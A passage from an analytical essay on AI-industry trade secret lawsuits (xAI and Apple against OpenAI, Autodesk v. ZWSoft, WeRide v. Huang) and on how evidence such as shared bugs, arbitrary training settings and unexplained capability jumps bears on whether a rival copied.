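xAI accused one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, of copying on that scale. Li worked on reinforcement learning and other post-training for its Grok 4 model. OpenAI offered him a job on 28 July 2025, and he had accepted by 1 August. xAI alleges that he uploaded its entire source code base to a personal cloud account and signed a false statement that he had returned or deleted all confidential material. It sued him that August, alleging that he had admitted the theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

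On 2 September xAI obtained a temporary restraining order that required Li to hand over devices and accounts. The order also barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its information, and OpenAI revoked his offer. Beck Reed Riden observes that winning the order later hurt xAI's case against OpenAI, because Li never started work there.

According to Li's court filings, FBI agents searched his home, car, hotel room and person the day before xAI sued, and took phones, computers and a flash drive. He also says in the filings that he is formally the subject of a federal criminal investigation. Li then invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself in response to many of xAI's questions. Judge Lin, who was also hearing the case against OpenAI, ordered him to testify but let him refuse individual questions. He has refused to say whether he shared any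 xAI secrets with OpenAI. No charge against him appears to have become public by early December 2026.

The search is some evidence that Li took files, since agents need probable cause to get a warrant. His silence is weaker evidence. A civil court may hold it against him, but a lawyer would advise an innocent client under investigation to stay silent too.

### The eight departures

xAI sued OpenAI itself on 24 September 2025, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Its complaint named eight former employees, but the evidence was very uneven. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes the allegations about seven of them.

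| Former employee | Allegation | Gap in the case against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Uploaded the whole code base | He never worked there |
| Jimmy Fraiture | Copied files, including a recording of Musk discussing the company's plans | No facts showing that he used them at OpenAI |
| Two others | Kept work chats and shared information with a third party | xAI did not identify the third party |
| One other | Tried to open an xAI document about data centres after joining OpenAI | The attempt failed |
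| Two others | Left for OpenAI | xAI did not say that they took anything |

OpenAI says that Fraiture deleted the files before he joined. Judge Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. She wrote that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", but that it had alleged nothing about "the conduct of OpenAI itself". Two employees had messaged the same OpenAI recruiter over an encrypted app around the time they copied files, but she did not think this made it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged the copying. She also worried that if a company were liable because a new hire turned out to have taken files from an earlier job, even if the company never used them, hiring anyone from a competitor would be a legal risk.

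According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI alleged that OpenAI built xAI's methods into its own training systems. But the judge found no facts in the complaint to support a claim of use, and asserting use without such facts is not enough.

### Why asking about past work is not inducing theft

xAI filed a new complaint in March, built around a presentation that Li had given while interviewing at OpenAI. Judge Lin dismissed it on 15 June 2026, this time without leave to amend. Her reasoning on inducement, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, has five steps:

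1. OpenAI induced theft only if it told or encouraged Li to take or reveal xAI's secrets.
2. OpenAI asked him to present the technical side of a past project and to meet the leaders of its own reinforcement learning and post-training teams. Asking candidates about their work is a routine part of hiring.
3. An engineer can talk about a subject without revealing secrets about it, and xAI gave no facts showing that this talk required any.
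4. OpenAI stayed interested in Li after the talk. That could count as encouragement only if it knew, or should have known, that he had revealed trade secrets.
5. xAI's facts did not show that it knew or should have known.

The second and third steps seem right as a matter of evidence. A company will ask about a candidate's past work whether it wants a competitor's secrets or only wants to know if the candidate is any good, so the question has a likelihood ratio close to 1. xAI replied, correctly, that asking for a technical presentation on a competitor's proprietary methods is different from asking about work experience, but it had no facts showing that OpenAI's request mentioned proprietary methods.

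The fifth step was a closer call. xAI alleged that the first slide had the words "confidential material" on it, and that later slides covered xAI's training recipes, which methods had worked best, and problems it had found in training. The label would show that OpenAI's interviewers knew they were hearing trade secrets only if three things were true, and the judge saw an innocent alternative to each.

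| What xAI needed | The judge's alternative |
|---|---|
| Li showed the label or read it aloud | He used the slides as notes for a spoken talk |
| The interviewers took "confidential" to mean confidential to xAI | It referred to Li's own agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment secret |
| They realised that the material was a trade secret | They thought it was merely sensitive |

The second alternative is a little far-fetched, because the slides mentioned xAI and Grok in several places, but the other two are quite ordinary. xAI also weakened its position by not filing the slides, so the judge could not tell how detailed they were. She contrasted the case with one brought by the drug company Genentech, whose rival had allegedly received a report with Genentech's name on the cover, the words "Internal Only", and a warning not to show it to others.

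Judge Lin also wrote that even if OpenAI had known what it was hearing, "mere passive receipt" of a secret is not acquisition, because she read the Defend Trade Secrets Act as requiring active conduct. On that reading, a company could knowingly listen to a stolen secret in an interview without liability, provided it hadn't sought the secret and didn't use it or pass it on. This makes evidence of receipt much less useful to an owner than the Act's wording suggests. But it is one trial judge's reading. xAI cited an appeals court decision that defined acquiring as coming into possession. Judge Lin set that decision aside because it interpreted Idaho's law and did not address passive receipt, but another court might follow it.

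Both rulings were about whether xAI's complaint was adequate. Neither established that Li had kept xAI's secrets to himself, so the dismissal is not evidence that he did.

### Inevitable disclosure

In some other states, xAI could have argued inevitable disclosure. Under this doctrine, a company can ask a court to restrict a former employee's new job without evidence of copying, by arguing that someone doing such similar work can't avoid using what they know. The best-known example is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), in which a federal appeals court applied Illinois law. A PepsiCo manager who knew the company's plans for the coming year had accepted a job at Quaker, which sold competing drinks. The court upheld an order that kept him out of the job for about five months, partly because he had not been candid about leaving.

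Beck Reed Riden traces California's rejection of the inevitable disclosure doctrine to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), in which a state court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a promise not to compete, which California refuses to enforce against employees. Illinois enforces reasonable promises of this kind, so an order delaying someone's new job fits better with the rest of its law.

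The argument for the doctrine is that remembered secrets are hard to trace. An engineer who knows that a former employer spent months on a training method that failed will steer a new employer away from that method, perhaps without noticing. No log will record the advice, and by the time its effect shows in a product, the former employer's lead may be gone. A court that can act only on evidence of disclosure will usually be too late to protect such secrets.

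But the doctrine relies on facts that are true of honest and dishonest employees alike. Every senior engineer knows secrets, and most look for similar work. An order based on those facts alone punishes people who have done nothing wrong, and gives the old employer a non-compete agreement it never negotiated or paid for. The public may lose too. Lemley credits the freedom of California employees to join a competitor with helping to create Silicon Valley.

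The second argument seems stronger to me when knowledge and a similar job are the only evidence, and weaker when the employee has also lied about where they are going. -

### Apple's evidence from devices

Apple's suit concerns consumer devices, not AI models, but it also began with employees who left for OpenAI, and Apple has far more detailed evidence of what they did. On 10 July 2026 it sued OpenAI, io and two former employees: Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who joined OpenAI in January 2026, and Tang Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. All the defendants deny wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether anyone took a trade secret.

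Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop and found that a login bug still let him into the company's shared network folders. While working for OpenAI, he allegedly downloaded dozens of files over several weeks, including some about unreleased products. Apple's server logs suggest that the few other people affected by the bug took nothing. If so, the bug alone doesn't explain the downloads. Apple also has messages that Liu left on a former colleague's work laptop. In them he allegedly called his access "so funny" and advised the colleague on how to "avoid trouble with the security team" when copying files.

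Apple makes the kind of allegations about recruitment that xAI lacked. It says Tan told candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "Actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell", and that OpenAI asked for "CAD/design artifacts" and "prototypes". One candidate remarked that he "didn't even know we could take those from the office". Asking for an employer's property goes well beyond asking about past work, and the person who allegedly asked was a senior officer of OpenAI. The requests may have been innocent, since hardware designers often show samples of their work, and a part from a phone already on sale reveals little that a competitor couldn't learn by buying the phone. That explanation would be much weaker if the parts came from unreleased products.

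In August Apple added its claim about at least 11 more former employees, alleging "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360. Its latest allegation, reported by Faisal (2026) in *Apple Now Accuses OpenAI of Taking 481 Trade Secrets, Up From 104*, is that Tan cloned his work MacBook onto a personal one in January 2024, less than two weeks before he left, and so copied tens of thousands of confidential files. Tan had sworn in August 2026 that he took "diligent steps" to remove all Apple information from his devices, which Apple calls "plainly false". A clone is strong evidence that he had the files, but weaker evidence of what he wanted them for, because people also clone laptops to keep their photos and contacts. Proof that he opened particular files after joining io would be stronger evidence of his purpose.

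Apple listed 104 allegedly stolen secrets in August and at least 481 on 30 November. Claims Journal's *Apple Alleges 481 Secrets Stolen by OpenAI Are 'Tip' of Iceberg* (2026) reports that the new list extends to product strategy, costs, sales and personnel. The total doesn't show how many thefts occurred, because one cloned laptop could contain hundreds of secrets and Apple decides what counts as a single secret.

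### What the court has ordered

Apple has already obtained evidence that xAI never did. On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered the defendants to quickly hand over a limited set of records and allowed Apple to question three individuals and the companies under oath, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that he called some of Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken".

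Three days later he approved an agreement between the two sides. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) explains that the defendants promised not to use Apple's confidential information, and to provide Apple's expert with forensic images of devices and accounts that hold it. An Apple spokesperson has since said that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop using" the information. The order contains no finding that OpenAI had used it, although the spokesperson's wording suggests one.

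The judge heard OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 14 October and apparently had not ruled on it by early December. He also had not decided whether Apple may add its new allegations. The trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027.

### OpenAI's replies

Apple alleges in its complaint that it warned OpenAI in February and got no response. OpenAI replies in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that Apple's lawyer emailed the wrong person after confusing two surnames. The emails OpenAI published only partly support this. In a follow-up message, the lawyer did thank OpenAI's general counsel for a phone call he had actually had with a former Apple employee, and the general counsel complained to Apple in writing. But the lawyer apologised only for that message. The subject line of his first email had already referred to former Apple employees at OpenAI keeping confidential information. The timing matters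 because a company's liability can depend on when it had reason to know of such conduct.

OpenAI also published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for help after he had left. He answered some technical questions and told his former colleagues which folder to search. The messages provide an innocent reason for his continued contact with Apple's work, and make Apple look careless about its secrets. No one in the messages asks him to download files from Apple's network. OpenAI blames "residual access" that Apple fails to remove when people leave. That could explain how Liu could reach the files, but not why he would download dozens of them.

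In its countersuit of 27 November, OpenAI argues that Apple encourages staff to use personal devices and accounts for work, then prevents them from separating work data from personal data when they leave. OpenAI calls this "a trap", as quoted by Inquisitr. If OpenAI is right, many honest people leave Apple with its files. If 60% do, finding Apple files on a former employee's laptop would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.7, and investigators would need to concentrate on what the person did with the files.

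### OpenAI's accusation against Apple

OpenAI has made a similar accusation against a man who joined from Apple, stayed six months and then returned to Apple. In October it told the court that he had sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Employee Sent Over 100 Confidential Files* (2026) reports that the files allegedly included images of an unreleased device, and that he sent some of them just after midnight on his last day. OpenAI later suggested that he may have joined in order to steal them. The timing is poor evidence for that, because someone who decided to take the files only when leaving would also have sent them on his last day.

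OpenAI also says it understands that he gave a presentation on its product plans to senior Apple executives. If he did, Apple received the information, but on Judge Lin's reading OpenAI would still have to show that Apple sought, used or disclosed it.

Apple says that OpenAI raised the matter on a Friday afternoon, and that by Monday it had searched and found no confidential OpenAI information. Apple asked for more detail so that it could search again, but OpenAI went to court instead. A weekend search based on so little detail could easily miss files in a personal account. If the search had a 40% chance of finding such files when they were there, finding none would reduce the odds that Apple has them by only 40%.

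## Signs of copied code and methods

When an engineer brings a former employer's training method to a new job, the owner still has to show that the new employer used it. This can be hard because a developer can rewrite the method in new code, or follow it from memory, without keeping any of the original code. Copied weights are easier to trace because they stay measurably similar to the original through further training.

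AI labs and universities also publish so many techniques that an outsider can rarely tell whether a rival learned one from a paper or from a stolen document. A trade secret claim can fail if the method was already widely known. In April 2026 a federal appeals court reversed a jury's finding of trade secret theft over a cosmetic implant because the ideas were generally known, according to IP Update's *Patent disclosure erases trade secret protection*.

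A copied method may also have no visible effect on the finished model. If a trick makes training 10% cheaper, the rival can keep the savings and release the same model it would have released anyway.

### Does a model's opacity hide its origins?

Sarah Tishler, who wrote Beck Reed Riden's analysis of the xAI dismissal, thinks the use of stolen trade secrets is unusually hard to prove in AI. In an ordinary case the owner can see the use from outside, as when a salesman leaves with a customer list and six months later his new employer is calling the customers. But even the companies that build leading AI models can't fully explain how the models work. Tishler quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2024, "We certainly have not solved interpretability", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote much the same in 2025. She says that without deep access to the rival's systems, an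 owner may therefore be unable to show that one stolen file contributed to one capability.

Foley Hoag's *Litigating Trade Secret Claims Focused on Generative AI* describes both AI companies' code and their models as "often opaque".

People can read the code that trained a model, the records of earlier experiments, and the configuration files, which list the settings for each training run. Altman and Amodei were talking about the opacity of the trained model itself, whose billions of weights nobody can read like a document. An expert can recognize the owner's unpublished settings in a rival's configuration file without knowing how the resulting model works. Provenance tests can also show where weights came from, although nobody can explain what most of the weights do.

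Opacity does hide how much a particular method contributed to a model's abilities, but the law may not require the owner to prove that. In *Oakwood Laboratories LLC v. Thanoo* (Justia, 2021), a drug developer had spent two decades and more than $130 million on a way of making injectable microspheres, and a competitor then hired the scientist who had designed it. A federal appeals court held that "use" covers any way of taking advantage of a secret, including relying on it to "assist or accelerate research or development" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2021), and that the secret need not be the only source of the product. On that reading, a lab uses a stolen document if its engineers rely on it to choose their next experiment, even if nobody can find the effect in the weights. The decision doesn't bind the California courts where xAI and Apple sued.

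A method's contribution still matters for damages. An expert could estimate it by training small models with and without the method, though the difference might change at full scale.

Tishler's argument about access is stronger, because the readable records are on the rival's computers and the owner normally sees them only in discovery. To reach discovery, the owner also has to describe its secret precisely enough for the rival to respond. This is easier for a training recipe, which is a written procedure, than for a model's general ability.

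AI companies can win these cases at trial. In May 2026 a Delaware jury ordered the engine maker Cummins to pay the software company C3.ai $23.3 million, including $15.3 million for code modules, according to *Cummins Owes C3.ai $23 Million for Fuel Tool Trade Secret Theft* (2026). But Cummins had learned the secrets during a three-year partnership, so C3.ai presumably had little trouble showing how Cummins got them, an advantage xAI did not have.

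### The bugs in ZWCAD+

Before discovery, an owner has to look for signs of copying in what the rival sells. Autodesk, which makes the technical drawing program AutoCAD, found unusually good ones. Its Chinese competitor ZWSoft had built its programs on licensed code until 2012, when it announced ZWCAD+, supposedly written in-house. *Autodesk, Inc. v. ZWCAD Software Co., Ltd. et al* (2015), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes two errors that ZWCAD+ allegedly shared with versions of AutoCAD from several years earlier. When a user tried to colour in a clover and some flower petals, both programs coloured only the petals. Neither could trim certain lines where two overlapping shapes had similar radii.

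Shared bugs are a sign of copied code. A competitor such as ZWSoft has good reason to imitate what AutoCAD does well, and can do so lawfully by watching the program work, but it has no reason to imitate AutoCAD's faults. If ZWSoft's programmers had written their own code, they would have made their own mistakes, whereas copying the code would also copy the mistakes in it.

Shared bugs can have innocent causes. Both companies might have licensed the same faulty component, or ZWSoft might have reproduced a quirk on purpose so that old drawings would look the same. The trimming error could also be a coincidence, because rounding problems are common when a calculation depends on the difference between two nearly equal numbers, though that doesn't obviously explain the clover.

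Autodesk sued ZWSoft in the Netherlands as well as California. In April 2014 the court in The Hague ruled that Autodesk had not proved copying, since Autodesk acknowledged that different source code can produce similar functions. But Wong (2014), in *Autodesk Takes ZWCAD to Court for Copyright Infringement*, reports that the judge still ordered ZWSoft to deposit its source code with a custodian, because ZWCAD+ contained many AutoCAD functions that were useless to the user or could even count as errors. ZWSoft announced that the court had found no infringement, but the court had ruled only that Autodesk had not yet proved any.

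Judge Davila, who is now hearing Apple's case against OpenAI, refused to dismiss Autodesk's suit in California in May 2015. Tishler quotes a line from his order about "identical idiosyncrasies and bugs" that only wholesale copying could explain, but the line is Autodesk's allegation, not a finding by the judge.

ZWSoft had already asked for a neutral expert to pick out the matching lines of code before Autodesk saw anything else. Later that month the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused the request and ordered both companies to exchange their complete source code within 21 days. By then a former ZWCAD+ project manager had offered to help Autodesk prove the copying. ZWSoft said he had threatened to sell its secrets after it denied him a bigger bonus.

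The companies settled that November. According to Autodesk (2015), ZWSoft had discovered that an employee had improperly used AutoCAD's intellectual property. ZWSoft withdrew ZWCAD+ from every market and paid an undisclosed sum. Digital Engineering 24/7's *ZWSoft, Autodesk Enter Lawsuit Settlement* (2015) adds that the employee had not told management, which is the account ZWSoft's managers would have preferred in a settlement. If it is true, ZWSoft's earlier denials were sincere but wrong, so a rival's sincere denial shouldn't count for much.

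### One useful choice and one pointless one

The same reasoning applies to training methods. In a hypothetical case, an owner's recipe has two unusual features. It saves the cleanest text for the last tenth of training, which makes the model noticeably better. It also skips every 1,017th batch of examples, which has no benefit for the model. An engineer added that step years ago to work around a faulty disk, and nobody removed it.

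The owner sues, obtains the rival's configuration files and looks for both features. The table uses invented numbers to show how each match alone would change a prior probability of 5% that the rival copied the recipe.

| Feature found in the rival's recipe | Chance if copied | Chance if not copied | Likelihood ratio | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanest text last | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 8% |
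| Every 1,017th batch skipped | 50% | 0.2% | 250 | 93% |

The first feature is poor evidence of copying, even though the owner probably cares far more about it and might have spent months of computing on it. Other labs keep finding the same good idea because their own experiments show that clean text works best at the end. No experiment would lead anyone to the number 1,017, so the 0.2% mostly allows for a common source, such as a contractor who worked for both companies.

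In this example, only half of the copied recipes still skip the same batches, since a competent engineer might notice the step and delete it. So if the rival's files don't contain that step, the odds of copying fall by only about half.

An arbitrary detail also has to be uncommon to be a sign of copying. Many programmers start their random number generators from 42 as a joke, and many projects keep the default settings of public software. The copyright notice in Huawei's Pangu code had a similarly innocent explanation, because Huawei acknowledged using open-source components.

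Comparing many details can also turn up matches by chance. If the owner compares 2,000 details, and each has a 0.2% chance of matching innocently, an honest rival will produce about four matches. An expert can address this by listing the details that would suggest copying before opening the rival's files, or at least by reporting how many comparisons found no match.

A match also doesn't show who copied whom. The two companies' dated records usually can.

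### New products and new patents

Courts have also accepted signs that depend on useful ideas, though these are generally weaker. In *Yeiser Research & Development LLC v. Teknor Apex Company et al* (US District Court for the Southern District of California, 2017), Teknor, a large hose manufacturer, had allegedly told a small family firm that it had no experience making compact garden hoses. The firm gave Teknor designs, prototypes and test results under a confidentiality agreement. In July 2015 Teknor said it wasn't working on anything new, but by that autumn, according to the complaint, it was secretly discussing its own compact hose with retailers.

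The judge let the claim over the hose's concept and design go ahead, noting that owners often have only circumstantial evidence, even after discovery. She dismissed the claims over marketing ideas and sales data because the complaint didn't connect them to Teknor's hose.

When a company suddenly makes something it couldn't make before, that rules out the innocent explanation that it was simply continuing its own earlier work. Teknor could still have hired an expert or taken apart hoses from a shop. The inference that Teknor had used the designs was reasonable because it had received them and had allegedly acknowledged that most of what it received was confidential.

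The sign is of little use when both companies are leading AI labs, because these labs mostly have the same abilities already. For example, OpenAI had released a model trained with reinforcement learning in 2024, well before Li and the others left xAI. The sign would be more informative if the rival were a new lab with no record of training large models. The court in *WeRide v. Huang* relied on a related sign, a product that appeared implausibly fast.

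A rival's patents can help an owner because they describe its methods in detail, with names and dates. Tishler recommends searching for patents that a rival files soon after an alleged theft, and cites *3D Systems v. Wynne*, a 2022 ruling that depended partly on such filings. Five people had left 3D Systems, a 3D printer maker, and founded a competitor, Intrepid Automation. Ex Parte's *Intrepid Automation Inc v. 3D Systems Corp* puts Intrepid's formation in August 2017 and its earliest patent priority date in July 2018. 3D Systems sued in 2021.

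The eleven-month timing alone is almost no evidence of theft (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), because people who leave a 3D printing company to start another will want patents on 3D printing whether or not they stole anything. A patent that repeated an arbitrary detail from an internal 3D Systems document would be much better evidence.

The court later rejected 3D Systems' claims at summary judgment, which is when a judge decides that there is nothing for a jury to resolve. In August 2026 a jury found that 3D Systems had itself wilfully taken Intrepid's secrets and awarded Intrepid $11.7 million, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2026), one of the law firms that represented Intrepid. Claims can fail for many reasons, so the rejection of 3D Systems' claims doesn't prove that the patents were misleading. But the ruling Tishler cites shows only that patent filings helped a claim past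 its first test.

The sign also arrives late. Stoel Rives' *Trade Secrets Challenges for Patent Prosecutors and Litigators* explains that a patent application becomes public 18 months after filing, by which time an AI lab may have replaced its models several times. Publication ends the secrecy of whatever the application discloses, so a rival that had stolen a valuable training method would have good reason not to patent it.

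### Experiments the rival never ran

Most ideas for improving a model don't work, and testing them takes computing time, so a list of an owner's failed experiments is valuable to a rival. The *Yeiser* order quotes an earlier Delaware ruling that misappropriation includes using someone's idea "as a means to understand what pitfalls to avoid". xAI had a similar concern when it alleged that Li's interview slides covered problems the company had found in training.

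Stolen knowledge of which approaches fail leaves very little evidence, because a rival that has it doesn't try those approaches. The only sign may be that its experiment records lack the failed runs you would expect.

How much the gap proves depends on what the rival could have learned honestly. Suppose there are three separate design problems, each with six plausible approaches, only one of which works. A lab choosing at random would have a 1 in 216 chance of getting all three right at the first attempt. If published papers or ordinary experience point to the right approach half the time, and the lab guesses otherwise, its chance is about 58% on each problem and 20% on all three. The likelihood ratio then falls from as much as 216 to about 5. It would be lower still if one paper covered all three problems.

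Records can also have gaps for innocent reasons, such as when engineers delete failed runs to save storage or test an idea on a spare machine without logging it. A message from a new hire can be better evidence than a gap. If the new hire told colleagues not to bother with an approach that neither the rival nor any published paper had tested, the owner would have a dated trace of where the knowledge came from.

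### Code rewritten by AI

Investigators have traditionally looked for matching passages in two programs. Anyone disguising stolen code had to rename and reorganise it by hand, and usually missed something. An AI coding tool can now rewrite a program in another language, with new names and a new structure, and the result may share hardly any text with the original.

These tools also make independently written code look more alike. Engineers at two companies who ask the same assistant for the same routine may get nearly the same answer. A match is now weaker evidence of copying, because copied code is less likely to match than it used to be and independent code is more likely to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that long matching passages once appeared in 80% of copied programs and 1% of independent ones, making them 80 times as common in copied programs. If AI tools change those figures to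 20% and 4%, they are only 5 times as common.

Even if a rival has rewritten the code, an expert can still compare how the two programs behave. The expert can run the owner's and the rival's training code on the same small dataset and check whether they process examples in the same order, fail on the same unusual inputs, or share an arbitrary quirk, such as skipping the 1,017th batch. Odd constants and the layout of saved files may also survive a rewrite, because changing them can break other software. But if someone uses a tool to tidy the code, it may remove pointless steps or fix shared bugs, which are the best evidence of copying.

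Using an AI tool to disguise copied code can leave evidence. The law firm DLA Piper notes that AI platforms store prompts and outputs. If an engineer pasted the owner's code into a company account and asked for a version that looked different, the stored record would contain the original code, the request and probably the date. An engineer who ran an open-weight model on a private machine would leave no such record with a provider.

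## What a sudden jump in capability shows

A rival's code and experiment records are private, but everyone can see how good its models are. An owner often first becomes suspicious when a rival releases a much better model than the owner expected. The jump that matters is the gap between what the rival achieved and what its computing power, data, staff and time would predict. The size of the improvement means little by itself, because a company that trains on ten times as many chips should get a better model, and one that starts three years late should easily match an old model.

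### How long catching up should take

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest of these to quantify. Because training methods keep improving, a later developer needs less compute to reach the same level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed for a given level falls about sixfold each year. They placed 179 models on a single scale using scores on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to work out how much capability rises with compute alone, and attributed the rest of the progress to better algorithms.

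That gives a rough prediction for a rival with less compute than the owner:

years to catch up = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

The number of years a rival should need to match the owner's model is ln R ÷ ln g, where R is the owner's compute divided by the rival's and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If the rival has a tenth of the owner's compute and g is 6, it should match the model after 2.303 ÷ 1.792, or about 1.29 years (15 months).

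Suppose it takes three months instead. Three months of ordinary progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 6^(3/12), or about 1.57. The rest is unexplained:

unexplained factor = R ÷ g^(years taken) = 10 ÷ 1.57 ≈ 6.4

In other words, the rival did as well as if it had 6.4 times the compute it appears to have.

The formula leaves out staff and data. A rival with an unusually experienced team or better data than most should beat the prediction without taking anything, so an investigator also needs to compare it with companies that have similar staff and data. The formula also assumes that a small developer gains as much from new methods as a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many methods help more in bigger training runs. In his made-up example, one design improves efficiency by 10% in a small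 run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A rival with little compute may therefore need longer than 15 months, which would make a three-month match harder to explain.

### What else could fill the gap

A stolen training recipe could account for a factor of 6.4, but so could distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the answers of another company's model. Distillation gives the rival some of the benefit of compute that the other company paid for, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate.

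The sixfold rate already includes the effect of published papers, since most developers read them. But a company that has ignored them can still improve abruptly by adopting two years of other people's methods in one release, though this won't put it ahead of its competitors.

Some rivals also have more compute than they admit. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers took $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 100,000 chips. A lab using some of them would have good reason to understate its compute. If it did, its model would look implausibly efficient, even though the lab might have broken export law without taking anybody's secrets.

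Unpublished research is harder to check. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Anthropic's scores for three OpenAI models on a scale of general capability: 127 for GPT-4o, 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3. After pre-training, the three models predicted text almost equally well. The gains came mostly from reinforcement learning, so an outsider who looked only at pre-training compute would have found o1's improvement very hard to explain.

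*Over eight months of progress in two* examines a jump that Anthropic itself made, with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the model's progress largely to research advances, and interviewed the people involved to confirm that they had made them without significant help from AI. It also admitted that this was "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details are secret. Outsiders suspected that a larger training run had also contributed. If a company with a reputation for copying had released the same model, it would have had the same difficulty proving how it made the progress, and fewer people would have believed it.

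Finally, the rival may not have caught up. It may have trained on questions like those in a public benchmark, or concentrated on the skills the benchmark covers. An investigator can test this with new, private questions. If the rival's gain on the benchmark disappears on the new questions, there is no jump in capability to explain.

### Errors in the inputs

The factor of 6.4 depends on two figures that companies usually keep secret. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, had put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶. Nesov now thinks several of them used fewer than 10²⁶ (reply to backslashN, 2026, in *backslashN's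 Shortform*), which would make the old estimate at least three times too high for those models.

An error of that size changes the conclusion, especially if the rival has also understated its own compute:

| What is wrong with the estimates | True ratio of compute | Expected time to catch up | Unexplained factor after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 15 months | 6.4 |
| Rival really used twice as much | 5 | 11 months | 3.2 |
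| Owner really used a third as much | 3.3 | 8 months | 2.1 |
| Both | 1.7 | 3.4 months | 1.1 |

The three months in the last row is about what anyone should have expected. Anthropic at least knows its own compute, so it would not make the second error about Claude. A journalist or government agency comparing the two companies could make both errors.

The ratio can also make a quick match look less surprising than it is. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. If so, a typical rival needs more compute than Anthropic to reach the same level.

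The sixfold rate is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues' estimates from three Llama families ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used a threefold rate. The rival should take 25 months to catch up at the threefold rate and 7 months at the fiftyfold rate. The choice of rate matters less if the rival catches up in three months, because little progress of any kind happens in that time. The unexplained factor is then 7.6 at the threefold rate and 3.8 at the fiftyfold rate.

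Release dates can also make the gap between two models look shorter than it was. If the owner finished its model six months before releasing it, and the rival released its own as soon as it was ready, a three-month gap between releases means a nine-month gap between training runs. Using nine months instead of three reduces the factor from 6.4 to 2.6.

A sudden jump in capability is limited evidence of theft. Suppose an investigator's estimates of the unexplained factor are right to within a factor of four about two-thirds of the time. A rival that is exactly on trend would appear to have an unexplained factor of 6.4 or more about 9% of the time. If half of rivals with a stolen recipe would show a factor that large, the likelihood ratio is about 5.6. Distillation, smuggled chips and the other explanations could easily raise the 9% to 25%, which would lower the ratio to 2.

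Ho and colleagues tried to detect jumps automatically by looking for a bend in the trend of capability over time. When they ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one in 38% of cases on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of at most 2.6. They recommend using it to choose what to investigate.

An investigator should compare the rival with the rest of the field as well as with its own past. Epoch AI, the research institute where several of Ho's team work, estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best models have improved 90% faster since April 2024, roughly when developers began to make reasoning models. A lab's progress in 2025 would have looked suspicious compared with its own pace in 2023, but most of its competitors had sped up as well.

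### WeRide and the ten-week demonstration

Courts have considered implausible speed as evidence of theft. The best-known AI example is from self-driving cars, in a case before Judge Davila.

Jing Wang left the Chinese technology company Baidu to found WeRide with four others in early 2017. Kun Huang, who had also worked at Baidu, joined as its head of hardware. WeRide later removed Wang as chief executive. Huang began looking for another job in the spring of 2018 and joined ZZX, a Chinese competitor closely connected with a new US company called AllRide.

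According to Judge Davila's order in *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang*, WeRide found from its own systems that Huang had copied 1,192 files from a shared work laptop to a USB drive on 7 August 2018, six days before he left the company. The same day, he deleted files from that laptop, cleared its browsing history and erased his other work computer. Someone opened several hundred of the copied files after he had left. Huang didn't dispute that the files were confidential, but pointed out that WeRide had found none of its ten listed trade secrets on the drive.

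On 22 October, ten weeks after Huang's last day at WeRide, ZZX showed a video of its car at a recruiting event in Nanjing. In just under three minutes of footage, the car drove with nobody in the driver's seat, steered and braked smoothly, used a detailed map, stopped for pedestrians and changed lanes to pass slower vehicles. WeRide's expert, the robotics professor Matthew Walter, considered it impossible to develop the technology independently in ten weeks.

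The ten weeks are counted from the day Huang left, not from the day his new employer started work. Davila himself noted that the company had a team of engineers before Huang arrived. They may also have had a head start, since Baidu had published the code of its self-driving platform, Apollo, in 2017. Walter said that WeRide's source code was not public. That is a good answer to the claim that its secrets were common knowledge, but it doesn't show that the new employer needed WeRide's code, because different code can also make a car stop for pedestrians.

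WeRide had itself moved quickly. It completed a test on public roads in June 2017, only months after its founding and faster than any other company in the field. Its founders already had years of experience at Baidu. Looking only at how many weeks a company took would miss this kind of innocent explanation.

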